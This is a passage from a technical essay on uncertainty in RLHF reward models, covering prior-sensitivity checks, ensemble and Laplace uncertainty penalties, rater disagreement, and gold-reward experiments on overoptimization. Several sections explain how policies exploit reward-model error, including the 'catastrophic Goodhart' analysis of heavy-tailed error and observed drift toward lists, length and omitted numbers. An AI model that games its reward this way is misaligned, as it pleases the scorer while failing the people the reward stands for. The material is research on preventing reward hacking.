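Doubling the prior's power cuts the uninformed standard deviation from 1 to 0.71 and barely changes the informed one. Doubling the likelihood's power reduces only the informed one. With k = 1, doubling the prior's power lowers the lead that a response at (1, 1) needs over one at (1, 0) from 0.91 to 0.62. Doubling the likelihood's power raises that lead from 0.91 to 0.93, because the extra evidence makes only the familiar response more certain.

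The last column generalizes to any linear head. For a response with vector z, define the prior's share as

λ zᵀH⁻²z / zᵀH⁻¹z.

This is the rate at which the variance falls as the prior's power rises from 1, as a fraction of the variance. The likelihood's share replaces λ zᵀH⁻²z with zᵀH⁻¹(H − λI)H⁻¹z, and the two shares add up to 1. Both calculations hold the weights w = p(1 − p) in H fixed. For a linear head with a Laplace approximation, we can therefore compute the prior's share of each response's uncertainty from H without drawing samples. That share changes with λ.

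The usual threshold would be too lenient here. After the body-fat model's priors were corrected, the data determined its coefficients almost completely, and their likelihood sensitivities were between 0.08 and 0.10. By symmetry, a direction that the prior determines completely should have a similar prior sensitivity. A response like (1, 0.1), with half its variance from the prior, would have prior and likelihood sensitivities of 0.04 to 0.05, so the threshold could miss it.

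The check has several other blind spots:

- **Flat priors.** Raising a constant to a power leaves it constant. If the prior on the uninformed weight is uniform between −3 and 3, the posterior is entirely the prior, yet the prior sensitivity is zero.
- **Location.** Power-scaling a Gaussian prior changes its width but not its center. Moving the center from 0 to 2 in an uninformed direction adds 2 to the mean reward of (0, 1), and power-scaling gives no hint of this.
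- **Large changes.** In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately used an unreasonable prior for one parameter. The check flagged that parameter but not the others, although their posteriors also differed from those under reasonable priors.
- **The rater model.** Changing the likelihood's power changes how much the labels count, not what they mean. In the earlier example of raters who favor length, doubling the prior's power moves the long response's lead by only about 0.005. The table of diagnoses would say that the data dominate, which is true, but the lead still has the wrong sign.

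Ensembles have a more basic problem. Five members provide only five draws, and the importance weights need a prior density at each draw, which ordinary training doesn't define. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues interpret the prior as equal point masses at the members' final parameters. Under that interpretation, raising the prior to any power leaves the masses equal, so the prior sensitivity is zero by construction. Retraining the ensemble with more varied starting parameters, or with stronger regularization towards them, would be a more informative test.

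For uncertainty over adapter weights, the difficulty is instead the number of dimensions. In d uninformed directions, the logarithm of the importance weight has a standard deviation of about |α − 1|√(d/2). For a 1% change in α, this is 0.45 with 4,096 directions, which is manageable. With ten million it is 22, so a single draw would receive almost all the weight. Refitting with a different λ avoids the problem but loses the method's main advantage, which is that it needs little computation.

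Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. In a direction the data don't inform, no value of λ would remove the warnings under a Gaussian prior, because the prior's share is 100% at every λ. A uniform prior would remove them, but the posterior would depend on it just as much. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend asking whether the sensitivity is surprising given what the modeler knows and, in complex models, testing the predictions that matter instead of individual parameters. For a reward model, those predictions would be differences in reward between responses the policy might choose.

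Nobody seems to have published such a test. A limited search of preprints found no power-scaling or similar prior-sensitivity checks of reward models. It did find new Bayesian reward models, including one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) designed to correct the overconfident scores of ordinary reward models. For a linear head, the test would take little more than one extra calculation with a matrix the method already computes.

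## Calculations: how an assumed shape or mixture changes the penalty

Power-scaling a Gaussian prior changes its width but leaves it Gaussian. An uncertainty penalty also depends on the shape of the distribution over rewards, so two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can require very different penalties. Assumptions about the raters affect the penalty too, because an even split of labels can mean that nobody has a preference or that two groups have strong, opposite preferences.

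### From a distribution to one number

Policy training needs a single reward for each response. If the reward model supplies a distribution p(r) instead, something has to reduce it to one number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two formulas for this effective reward, which differ only in sign:

effective reward = ±β log E[exp(±r/β)].

The plus version comes from applying Bayes' rule to the uncertain reward:

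1. Treat "this response is optimal" as an event with probability exp(r/β), after shifting rewards so that the highest possible one is zero.
2. Since r is unknown, average over it. The event's probability becomes E[exp(r/β)].
3. Use the starting policy π_ref as the prior over responses. The posterior is proportional to π_ref · E[exp(r/β)].
4. The exact solution for a known reward is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so the effective reward is β log E[exp(r/β)].

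The exponential is convex, so this is never below the mean reward, and uncertainty makes a response more attractive. This differs from the earlier result, in which averaging over a linear head's posterior gives the ordinary update, because here the average is over exp(r/β) rather than the reward itself, which gives high values extra weight. Treating exp(r/β) as a probability is informal for a Gaussian, which has no highest possible reward.

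The minus version comes from a worst-case argument. An imagined adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them:

1. The adversary minimizes E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).
2. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q*(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/β), which is p tilted towards low rewards.
3. Substituting Q* back in cancels the reward terms and leaves −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

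This value never exceeds the mean. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, the two versions are exactly μ + s²/(2β) and μ − s²/(2β). In the previous section, limiting how far an adversary could move gave a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. If moving instead counts against the adversary's objective, the penalty is proportional to the variance.

The choice between a variance penalty and a penalty of one standard deviation makes a large difference in directions that the comparisons never vary, because the variance penalty squares the effect of an arbitrary prior width. In the two-direction head with β = 0.1 and a variance penalty, the response at (1, 1) needs a mean reward 5 higher than the response at (1, 0) to win when λ = 1, and 500 higher when λ = 0.01. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the required differences are 0.9 and 9.9.

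One advantage of a variance penalty is that an unknown constant shared by all responses to a prompt has no effect on the policy, provided the constant is independent of everything else. Variances of independent quantities add, so the constant lowers every response's effective reward by the same amount. The same constant distorts a standard-deviation penalty, as an earlier example showed.

β is the usual KL coefficient, but here it also sets how strongly the adversary is restrained. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* uses the same value for both for simplicity but notes that they need not be equal. With a shared value, loosening the KL restraint on the policy also makes the penalty harsher.

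### Mean, minimum and variance rules

Coste and colleagues had proposed three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. All three follow from the minus formula:

| Rule | How it follows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | β goes to infinity, so the adversary can't afford to move | Uncertainty should not affect the choice |
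| Minimum | β goes to zero, so moving is free | The lowest member is the worst case, however many members agree with it |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Exact if p is Gaussian, with multiple 1/(2β) | A symmetric bell shape |

A ten-member ensemble shows how much the assumed shape can matter. Eight members score a response 2, and two score it −1, perhaps because they detected a flaw. The mean is 1.4 and the estimated variance is 1.6.

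| β | Adversary's weight on the two low members | Exact minus formula | Gaussian formula | Exact plus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 99% | −0.20 | −0.20 | 1.89 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.80 | 1.94 |

At β = 1 the Gaussian formula isn't cautious enough, because it doesn't account for the long lower tail. When β is below a third, it gives a value below −1, the lowest score from any member. At β = 0.25, for example, it gives −1.8. The exact value there is −1 + 0.25 × log 5 = −0.60, because the adversary moves nearly all the weight to the two low members, a shift with a divergence of log 5. If one member in ten had dissented instead of two, the exact value would be −1 + 0.25 × log 10 = −0.42. The minimum rule would return −1 in both cases.

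*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests that the variance rule's success in experiments, which the next section covers, means that real ensembles are roughly symmetric with a single peak. This inference is weak, because in the example the Gaussian formula agrees with the exact one at β = 0.5 even though the ensemble has two peaks and is strongly lopsided. A researcher who tunes the multiple of the variance could find a value where the two formulas agree even when the scores are far from Gaussian.

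The same work proposes correcting the Gaussian formula for lopsided distributions by adding higher-order terms. The next term is the third central moment divided by 6β². In the example this moment is −2.6, so at β = 0.25 the correction moves the result from −1.8 to about −8.7, even further from the right answer. The correction is useful only when β is large compared with the spread of the scores, where the Gaussian formula is already most accurate.

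### What a small ensemble can measure

Even if the scores are Gaussian, a variance estimated from K members has a relative error of about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 members. With a true variance of 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty should be 5, but with five members its typical error is about 3.5.

Applying the exact formula directly to the scores avoids the Gaussian assumption, but it gives too high a reward on average, and at small β a single low score dominates the result. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* therefore recommends the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, despite its faults.

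The choice of formula makes no difference if every ensemble member misses the flaw. If each member independently has a 20% chance of detecting it, all five members of a small ensemble will miss it 33% of the time. They then all give a reward of 2, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty and the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all return 2. Members built on the same backbone are not independent, so the real chance that they all miss the flaw is probably higher.

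### Same standard deviation, different tails

A more serious weakness of the exact formula is that E[exp(−r/β)] is finite only if the probability of very low rewards falls fast enough to offset the growth of the exponential. If the lower tail is heavy, meaning that it falls more slowly than any exponential, the expectation is infinite and the effective reward is minus infinity for every β.

The four distributions below all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the variance rule can't distinguish them:

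| Shape of p(r) | Effective reward, β = 1 | Effective reward, β = 0.5 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, −1 and 1, equally likely | −0.43 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| Gaussian | −0.50 | −1.00 | −2.06 |
| Double exponential | −0.69 | minus infinity | −2.34 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled | minus infinity | minus infinity | −2.24 |

The last column, the tail average that Brown and colleagues used, changes little between the Gaussian and the two heavier-tailed shapes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* therefore recommends rules based on quantiles or tail averages when p(r) may be heavy-tailed.

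A Laplace approximation always gives the penalty in the Gaussian row, even if the prior wasn't Gaussian. Suppose the prior on each weight is a Student's t distribution. In a direction the comparisons never vary, the true posterior equals the prior, so any response with even a small component in that direction has an effective reward of minus infinity. A Gaussian prior with the same standard deviation gives a modest penalty. More comparisons of the kind already collected can't determine which tail is right. The problem doesn't show up in a finite ensemble, because the average over a handful of scores is always finite.

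### Heavy-tailed reward error

Tails also matter in a different distribution, that of learned rewards across the starting policy's responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and ask whether a KL penalty alone can keep the error from doing damage.

If U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, it can't. They prove that for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The construction makes extremely high rewards slightly more common. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³:

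- Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 or more to the mean reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15.
- Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000,000 to 0.001% also adds about 10 or more, at a divergence of about 0.0003.

With a Gaussian reward of standard deviation 1, adding 10 to the mean would require a divergence of 50. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, a policy that stays very close to the starting one gains practically no true utility, however high its learned reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

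The result reverses when the error X and the true utility V are independent and both light-tailed. The exact policy multiplies each response's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so it selects for true utility as strongly as it would with no error. If V has no upper limit, lowering β raises the expected utility without bound. This holds at every β only if the tails fall faster than every exponential.

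Independence is essential, and it isn't enough for the learned reward to be right on average at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues that meets this weaker condition, true utility V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As one selects for ever higher learned rewards, the expected true utility goes back to zero, because the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large positive errors.

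They also looked at the tails of the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards did too, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found some with higher rewards, but the chat model would almost never write them. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03.

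Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. If errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured could not happen, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and utility are probably dependent. If they are, an uncertainty penalty is useful only when the reported uncertainty is large on responses that combine high error with low utility.

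### One pair, two groups of raters

So far p(r) has represented uncertainty about a single reward, but it can also represent people who want different things. Suppose two equally large groups of raters judge responses A and B. One group values A 2 reward units more than B, and the other values B 2 units more than A. Each of the 1,000 raters gives one label, and the labels split evenly.

A Bradley–Terry model with a single reward estimates a gap of 0. Each label adds a curvature of 0.25, so the standard deviation is 1/√250 = 0.06. A model with two groups can instead report that the gap is +2 for half the raters and −2 for the others. Its members choose A with probability 88% or 12%, which averages to 50%. The two models give every label the same probability, so the data can't favor either. The penalties, however, are very different. With B's reward fixed at zero:

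| Assumed raters | Gap between A and B | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minus formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 0 ± 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.002 |
| Two opposed groups | +2 or −2 | −2 | −1.33 |

A million labels wouldn't help. They would shrink 0.06 to 0.002 in the top row and leave the bottom row unchanged.

Comparing more pairs may not help either. If one group's rewards are r and the other's are −r, the average preference is 50% on every pair, as if every rater were indifferent. Groups that agree on some comparisons can be detected. Suppose both groups put B above C by 2, while one puts A above B by 2 and the other puts A below B by 2. The average preferences are then 50% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 74% for A over C. No single reward function fits these figures, because the 50% preference implies equal rewards for A and B, which would make the other two figures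 the same. But this evidence depends on assuming a logistic curve. A model in which raters' attention varies from pair to pair, like the one in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, could fit the same three figures without any groups.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the point without assuming any curve. For one pair, they distinguish the overall lean of the labels, the lasting disagreement between raters, and the share of responses that express no preference but have to be recorded as a choice. Anonymous forced-choice labels determine only the lean. An even split fits three extreme cases equally well:

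- every rater is tossing a coin between two real preferences
- half the raters always choose A and half always choose B
- nobody has a preference, and the interface forces them to pick.

Every case in between fits too. Saravanan and colleagues point out that these cases call for different actions: averaging out the noise, personalizing, or asking for more information. They prove that no test based on such labels can reliably identify the right one.

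### What would separate the groups

Asking the same rater twice helps separate noise from lasting disagreement between raters. In the two-group example, two labels from different raters disagree 50% of the time, while two labels from the same rater disagree 21% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement as the variance between raters' average answers, with choices counted as +1 and −1, and show that the difference between the two rates is exactly half this variance. Fifty repeated labels would usually be enough to distinguish 21% from 50%. The calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their tastes, so if raters remember and repeat their first answer, noise would look like a firm preference.

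An option to abstain shows how many raters have no preference, which repeats can't show. Saravanan and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which the ordinary labels looked the same in all three cases. A rule based on those labels alone did little better than guessing. Adding either repeats or abstentions resolved part of the ambiguity, and adding both identified the right action reliably. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues also found pairwise labels insufficient for separating hidden subgroups and argued for richer feedback, such as preferences among three responses.

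Longer rankings carry even more information. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by picking the best item with probability proportional to exp(reward), then the next best from those left, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k groups isn't identifiable from complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items. (Here k counts groups, not standard deviations.) Two groups therefore can't be identified from complete rankings of three or fewer items, including the single pair above, but they can be from complete rankings of four or more.

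A mixture model is not identifiable if even some of its mixtures are indistinguishable. Zhao and colleagues show that such cases are exceptional when there are enough items. With ten items, up to 24 groups can be recovered except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. With fewer items, indistinguishable mixtures are a practical concern. An earlier analysis of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Five candidates are too few to guarantee that four blocs can be recovered, even for almost all parameter values, so quite different blocs might explain the votes equally well.

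Most preference datasets contain pairs rather than rankings. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extend the negative result to partial rankings. Their result implies that pairwise comparisons alone don't identify two groups in general, however many items there are. Two groups become identifiable if each person ranks their top three items or ranks a set of four, or if the data combine choices from sets of two, three and four. Asking raters to fully rank four responses would therefore provide information that no number of isolated pairs can.

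Recording who gave each label also works if each person labels enough pairs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives each identified user a separate preference function over a fixed set of items. With only one label per user, such a model would have to rely on assumptions about how similar users are.

### When the model explains disagreement as error

A modeler who knows who the raters are still has to make assumptions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that everyone shares one reward and differs only in how reliably they act on it. The probability of choosing A over B is σ(m(x) · gap), where x describes the rater and m(x) is a multiplier for expertise. A rater whose multiplier is zero answers at random, and a rater whose multiplier is negative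 tends to pick the worse response.

They alternate between fitting the reward and fitting the multiplier m(x), derive confidence intervals for the rewards, and use the lower ends of those intervals to choose among candidate responses. They prove that the expected loss from this cautious choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. But doubling every m(x) and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so they must fix part of m(x) in advance.

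This model can be fitted to the two groups above, with 500 labels from each and each label's group known. If the modeler fixes the first group's multiplier at 1, the best fit is a true gap of +2 ± 0.14 and a multiplier of −1 for the second group. If the modeler fixes the second group's multiplier at 1 instead, the best fit is a true gap of −2 ± 0.14 and a multiplier of −1 for the first group. Both fits are perfect and have narrow intervals, but the modeler's choice of which multiplier to fix, made before seeing any data, determines whose preferences count as the true reward. The model makes sense when raters differ in skill, for example at checking code, but not when they differ in values.

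### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who gave the label or which criterion they used. They find that if all pairs are equally common, ordinary training on such data produces a reward that ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

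The Borda count can differ from the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average benefit is +1.2. But if everyone votes for what they prefer, the Bradley–Terry estimate is −log 4 = −1.4. If the minority gained only 1 unit, the labels would be identical, but the average would be −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons with hidden context aren't enough to determine how responses rank by average utility. The estimated ranking is correct if the variation caused by hidden context is independent across responses and has the same well-behaved distribution for each.

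Their alternative trains the model to output a distribution for each response. One version outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and sets the probability of preferring a to b to

Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Another version outputs probabilities for a fixed set of scores. Neither spread is meant to measure limited data, and neither disappears with more of it.

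The model assigns a response a wide spread when its results are less consistent than its mean would suggest. Suppose response a has a mean 2 units above b's, and b's standard deviation is 1. Response a should win 92% of the time if its standard deviation is also 1, but 74% if it is 3. Careless labels on a would have the same effect as lasting disagreement about it, so the spread mixes the two. The formula also treats the two rewards as independent draws, although the same person judges both responses.

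Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. They measured the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explained, leaving the rest to hidden context:

| Training data | Mean-and-variance version | Fixed-scores version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
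| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect that the combined data mix two criteria. On the same helpfulness labels, however, hidden context accounts for 11% of the variation in one version and 37% in the other. The assumed shape affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

They then used a cautious rule that scores each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of the prompts. The distributional models did worse when scored by their means, at 31% and 32%. With the cautious rule, these rates fell to 20% for the mean-and-variance version and 13% for the fixed-scores version. Accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%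 for the fixed-scores version and fell from 68.4% to 66.4% for the mean-and-variance version.

### How many groups

A modeler who wants explicit groups also has to choose their number, and data can't reliably determine it if the assumed shape of each group is even slightly wrong. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that, in this case, the posterior probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as data accumulate, because extra components keep improving the fit by correcting small errors in shape. If the prior caps the number, the posterior typically concentrates at the cap.

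They fitted Gaussian mixtures to simulated datasets of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two Gaussians, the posterior settled on the right number of components. The number kept growing as they added data when the points came from the more sharply peaked double exponential distribution, and also when only 1% of them came from a different distribution. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells and more types as they added cells.

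The theorem covers continuous data, so it doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no labels on a fixed set of pairs, which have only finitely many possible patterns. But something similar probably happens with rater groups, because if a group's choices don't quite follow the logistic curve, splitting it in two often improves the fit.

Whether this affects a penalty depends on the rule. In the setting that Cai and colleagues study, the estimate of the overall distribution converges to the truth even as the number of components grows, so a rule based on overall spread should be fairly stable. A rule that protects the worst-off group is not, because each extra split can produce a group with a lower reward, so its penalty would depend partly on the size of the dataset.

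### Disagreement and ignorance

The formulas treat a reward of "+2 or −2" the same way whether nobody knows the right value or people want different things. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which trains a reward model to output probabilities for a set of ratings, encourages this by presenting the spread of those ratings both as a measure of the model's confidence and as a way to represent disagreement among annotators.

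If the reward is unknown, however, choosing the response is a gamble that turns out well or badly for everyone together, and more labels can show which. If people disagree, half of them are certain to gain and half to lose, and more labels of the same kind only confirm the split. Risk aversion justifies a penalty when the reward is unknown, but when people disagree, the penalty reflects a judgment about how to trade one group's interests against another's.

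The jailbreak results are the best argument for penalizing both. The disagreement there was between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a response that rates very poorly on one criterion is often worth avoiding. A developer who doesn't know why labels conflict might reasonably want to be cautious by default.

In the college example, by contrast, the grant information has a mean reward of +1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4 across users. With k = 1, its penalized reward is −3.2, so the variance rule withholds information that would greatly benefit a minority and do little harm to everyone else. The 1st percentile is −1, so a rule based on that quantile also withholds it. The variance rule penalizes large benefits to a few people as heavily as equally large harms, and a low quantile ignores those benefits.

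A penalty on disagreement also favors bland responses. Suppose one group values A at +1 and B at −1, the other group has the opposite values, and everybody values response C at −0.3. A and B both have a mean of 0, so they rank above C. Under the minus formula with β = 1, A and B both fall to −0.43 and C ranks first. If the system could tell which group a user belonged to, it could give every user a response worth +1, but treating the groups' disagreement as uncertainty gives everyone −0.3.

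## Experiments on penalizing uncertainty with a simulated rater

The formulas in the previous section show how large a penalty is, but not whether it leads to better responses. Testing that requires the true reward, which is unknown when the raters are people, so most experiments use a simulated rater.

### The gold-reward design

Later studies copied the design that Gao and colleagues introduced:

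1. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people. It scores two responses to each prompt, and the higher-scoring response counts as preferred.
2. A smaller reward model learns from these labels.
3. The researchers optimize a policy against the smaller model's score, with or without an uncertainty penalty.
4. They score the resulting responses with the gold model.

The gold model can score far more responses than human raters could, so researchers can push optimization much further. Coste and colleagues scored 12.5 million responses, 12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts, and could see where the gold score began to fall.

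The gold model is a single consistent rater, so there are no groups with opposed tastes. It also supplies both the labels and the final scores, so none of its biases count as errors. If it scores long answers higher, then long answers are better by definition, whereas in the earlier example of raters with a length habit, the labels favored a response that was truly worse. The design can therefore test whether a penalty protects against limited data and poor generalization, but not whether it protects against a wrong model of the rater.

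Random label noise doesn't change this much. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random, so the better response won 75% of the time regardless of the gap in gold score. A Bradley–Terry model that fitted every pair exactly would give each one a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. The rater model is therefore wrong in these experiments too, but only mildly, because the better response in each pair is still more likely to win.

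### Five copies of one pretrained model

The gold model in the experiments by Coste and colleagues has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The policy has 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models have 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble has five reward models with the same pretrained backbone. The researchers compared the mean, minimum and variance rules from the previous section. In the variance rule, k is the number that multiplies the variance.

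With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached final gold scores about 30% higher than a single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Scoring by the ensemble's minimum or by the variance rule showed no overoptimization, but scoring by the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL term, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With either rule, a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

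Much of the benefit came from averaging five models, not from caution. Coste and colleagues also report how often each ensemble's responses beat those of a single reward model, by gold score. With 25% label noise:

| Reward model size | Optimization | Mean | Variance rule, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
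| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 points for best-of-n and 7 to 8 points for reinforcement learning. The larger gain for reinforcement learning makes sense because it can move the policy to responses that the starting model would almost never write. During training on noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% under a variance rule with k = 0.1. So the penalty kept the policy where the members agree, as its designers intended.

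A high gold score doesn't guarantee a good answer. When Coste and colleagues asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policies trained with the minimum and the variance rule both named Seattle–Tacoma International, which is the main airport but not the closest. Their answers also put it 43 and 70 miles away, but it is about 14 miles from the city center.

### Different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. Their main experiments used human preference labels for summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's replies. They had no gold model, so they used two automatic judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, which they prompted to choose the better response.

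They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from the reward models described earlier. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the members share a pretrained backbone and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. In a pretraining ensemble, each member also has its own pretraining run. For summaries chosen by best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's this often:

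| Reward used for choosing | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90% |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from ensembling. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and subtracting one standard deviation did slightly better only for the smaller models on summaries. If the backbone acts as a hidden prior, varying the pretraining seed is the closest any of these studies came to varying an ensemble's prior.

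In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the learned reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pretraining ensembles only at the smallest size. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models it evaluates shares some of their errors.

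The two studies' results may also differ because they ran the optimization differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during a single training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL coefficient, because a policy that passes through a given KL divergence early in a run may not yet have found the best way to exploit the reward at that divergence.

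Even the pretraining ensembles had errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked several changes in the policy's output during training:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data contained a list, among preferred and rejected replies alike. After training, about half of the policy's replies did.
- **Length and copying.** Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
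- **Missing numbers.** On a third task, where the reward was factual consistency with the source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A short, vague summary has little in it that could be false.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembling doesn't prevent these changes because all the members reward them. The evidence on lists is a little weaker, since policies trained on a single member reached the 50% level for only three of the five members. The figures also come from training on the ensemble's mean, so they don't show the effect of a penalty. A penalty might have reduced the lists, but it would have been small where all five members agreed.

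### Shared errors and reported spread

Ensemble members can agree closely even when their mean is far off. Suppose each member's error on a response has a standard deviation of 1, and 90% of the variance comes from a part that all members share. The ensemble's spread reflects only the other 10%, so the standard deviation across members is typically √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The error of a five-member mean has a standard deviation of √(0.9 + 0.1/5) ≈ 0.96, and using a hundred members only reduces it to 0.95.

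Optimization makes this worse. If 1,000 responses are equally good and the errors are Gaussian, the response with the highest mean score is overrated by about 3.1 on average. The spread is about 0.32 for every response, so penalizing the spread would hardly change which response scores highest.

Agreement among ensemble members is evidence that they are correct only if they would have disagreed had they been wrong. If only half of the variance is shared, the reported spread rises to 0.71 and the actual error falls to 0.77, so the two nearly match. Pretraining the members separately reduces the proportion of variance that is shared. But the members in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues still had the same architecture, pretraining corpus, preference labels and assumption about how raters choose, so their agreement isn't evidence that any of these is correct.

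### A Laplace posterior with an unreported prior

Yang and colleagues used the same gold-reward design to test the Laplace approximation, which they applied only to the reward model's LoRA adapter weights. The reward model has 70 million parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the gold model 7 billion. They generated 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts and chose among them by best-of-n, after subtracting either k standard deviations or k times the variance from each response's predicted reward.

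Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as the number of samples grew. The variance and standard-deviation penalties both improved it considerably. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially when choosing among fewer samples. The main results use k = 1, 3, 5 and 10, and further tests go up to 30. Performance got worse at the highest values of k, more so with the standard-deviation penalty.

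Yang and colleagues don't report the value of the prior precision λ, how they set it or any test that varies it. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method, includes a formula for choosing λ by maximizing the marginal likelihood on the training data. They may have used this formula, in which case λ would reflect only the directions that the comparisons cover, as in the two-direction example.

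λ matters in an unusual way here. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of methods of this kind, describes the posterior as centered on the maximum-likelihood weights, with λ entering only the covariance. The settings that Yang and colleagues report are consistent with this, because they trained with a weight decay of zero and so nothing pulled the weights towards the prior's center. Changing λ would then leave every predicted reward and the accuracy on held-out comparisons exactly as they were, and change only the penalty.

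### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The studies above date from 2023 and 2024 and used small models. Newer work has mostly changed how the uncertainty enters training.

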